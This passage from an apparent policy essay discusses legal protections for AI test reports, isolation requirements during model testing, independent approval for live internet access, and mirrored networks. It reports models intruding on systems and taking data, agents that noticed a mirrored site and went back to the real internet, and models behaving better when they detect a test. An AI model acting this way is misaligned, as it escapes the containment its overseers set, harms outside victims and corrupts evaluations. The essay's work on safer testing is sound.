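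Victims need detailed reports, but the details can be used against whoever provides them. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what engineers knew and when is useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as to other testers. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to lower a safeguard, because a documented risk analysis can help defend them against a charge of recklessness. But the same record could hurt a company that identified a risk and ignored it.

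American aviation law partly solves this problem. Crash victims can't use the official investigators' conclusions about the cause in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use the facts the investigators collected. A similar rule for AI tests could require the tester to give each victim the times of the intrusion, the commands the model sent and a list of the data it took, while protecting the tester's analysis of its own mistakes. This would help victims repair their systems and bring claims without punishing testers for studying their failures.

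### How much isolation to require

Strict isolation makes some tests less informative. A model may fail a task in isolation that it could complete by downloading a tool from the internet, and its developer might then release it with safeguards that are too weak. Any resulting harm would also fall on outsiders, so banning internet access completely during tests would not necessarily make the public safer.

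Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the tester conclude that they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. The American practices also allow whatever access a test needs, through a monitored gateway. These conditions are sensible, but the people who judge whether a test meets them are the same people who want realistic results. For tests with live internet access, a better rule would require approval from someone paid by neither the developer nor the tester.

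A tester can often get much of the realism of the live internet by storing copies of software registries and common websites inside a closed network. A model can then download what it needs and publish only to the copy. Trajectory's agents recognised a copy and went back to the real site, which they could not have reached from a closed network. A model may still behave better once it notices the copy, which matters more when the test measures behaviour rather than skill.

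A firm could then limit live internet access to a small share of runs. If it ran a hypothetical 1,000 simulations of 20 hours each and opened the internet for only 50, people would have to watch 1,000 hours instead of 20,000. The firm could also compare scores on the same tasks with and without the internet to measure how much isolation lowers them. If the difference is small, the firm would have little reason to keep the connection open.
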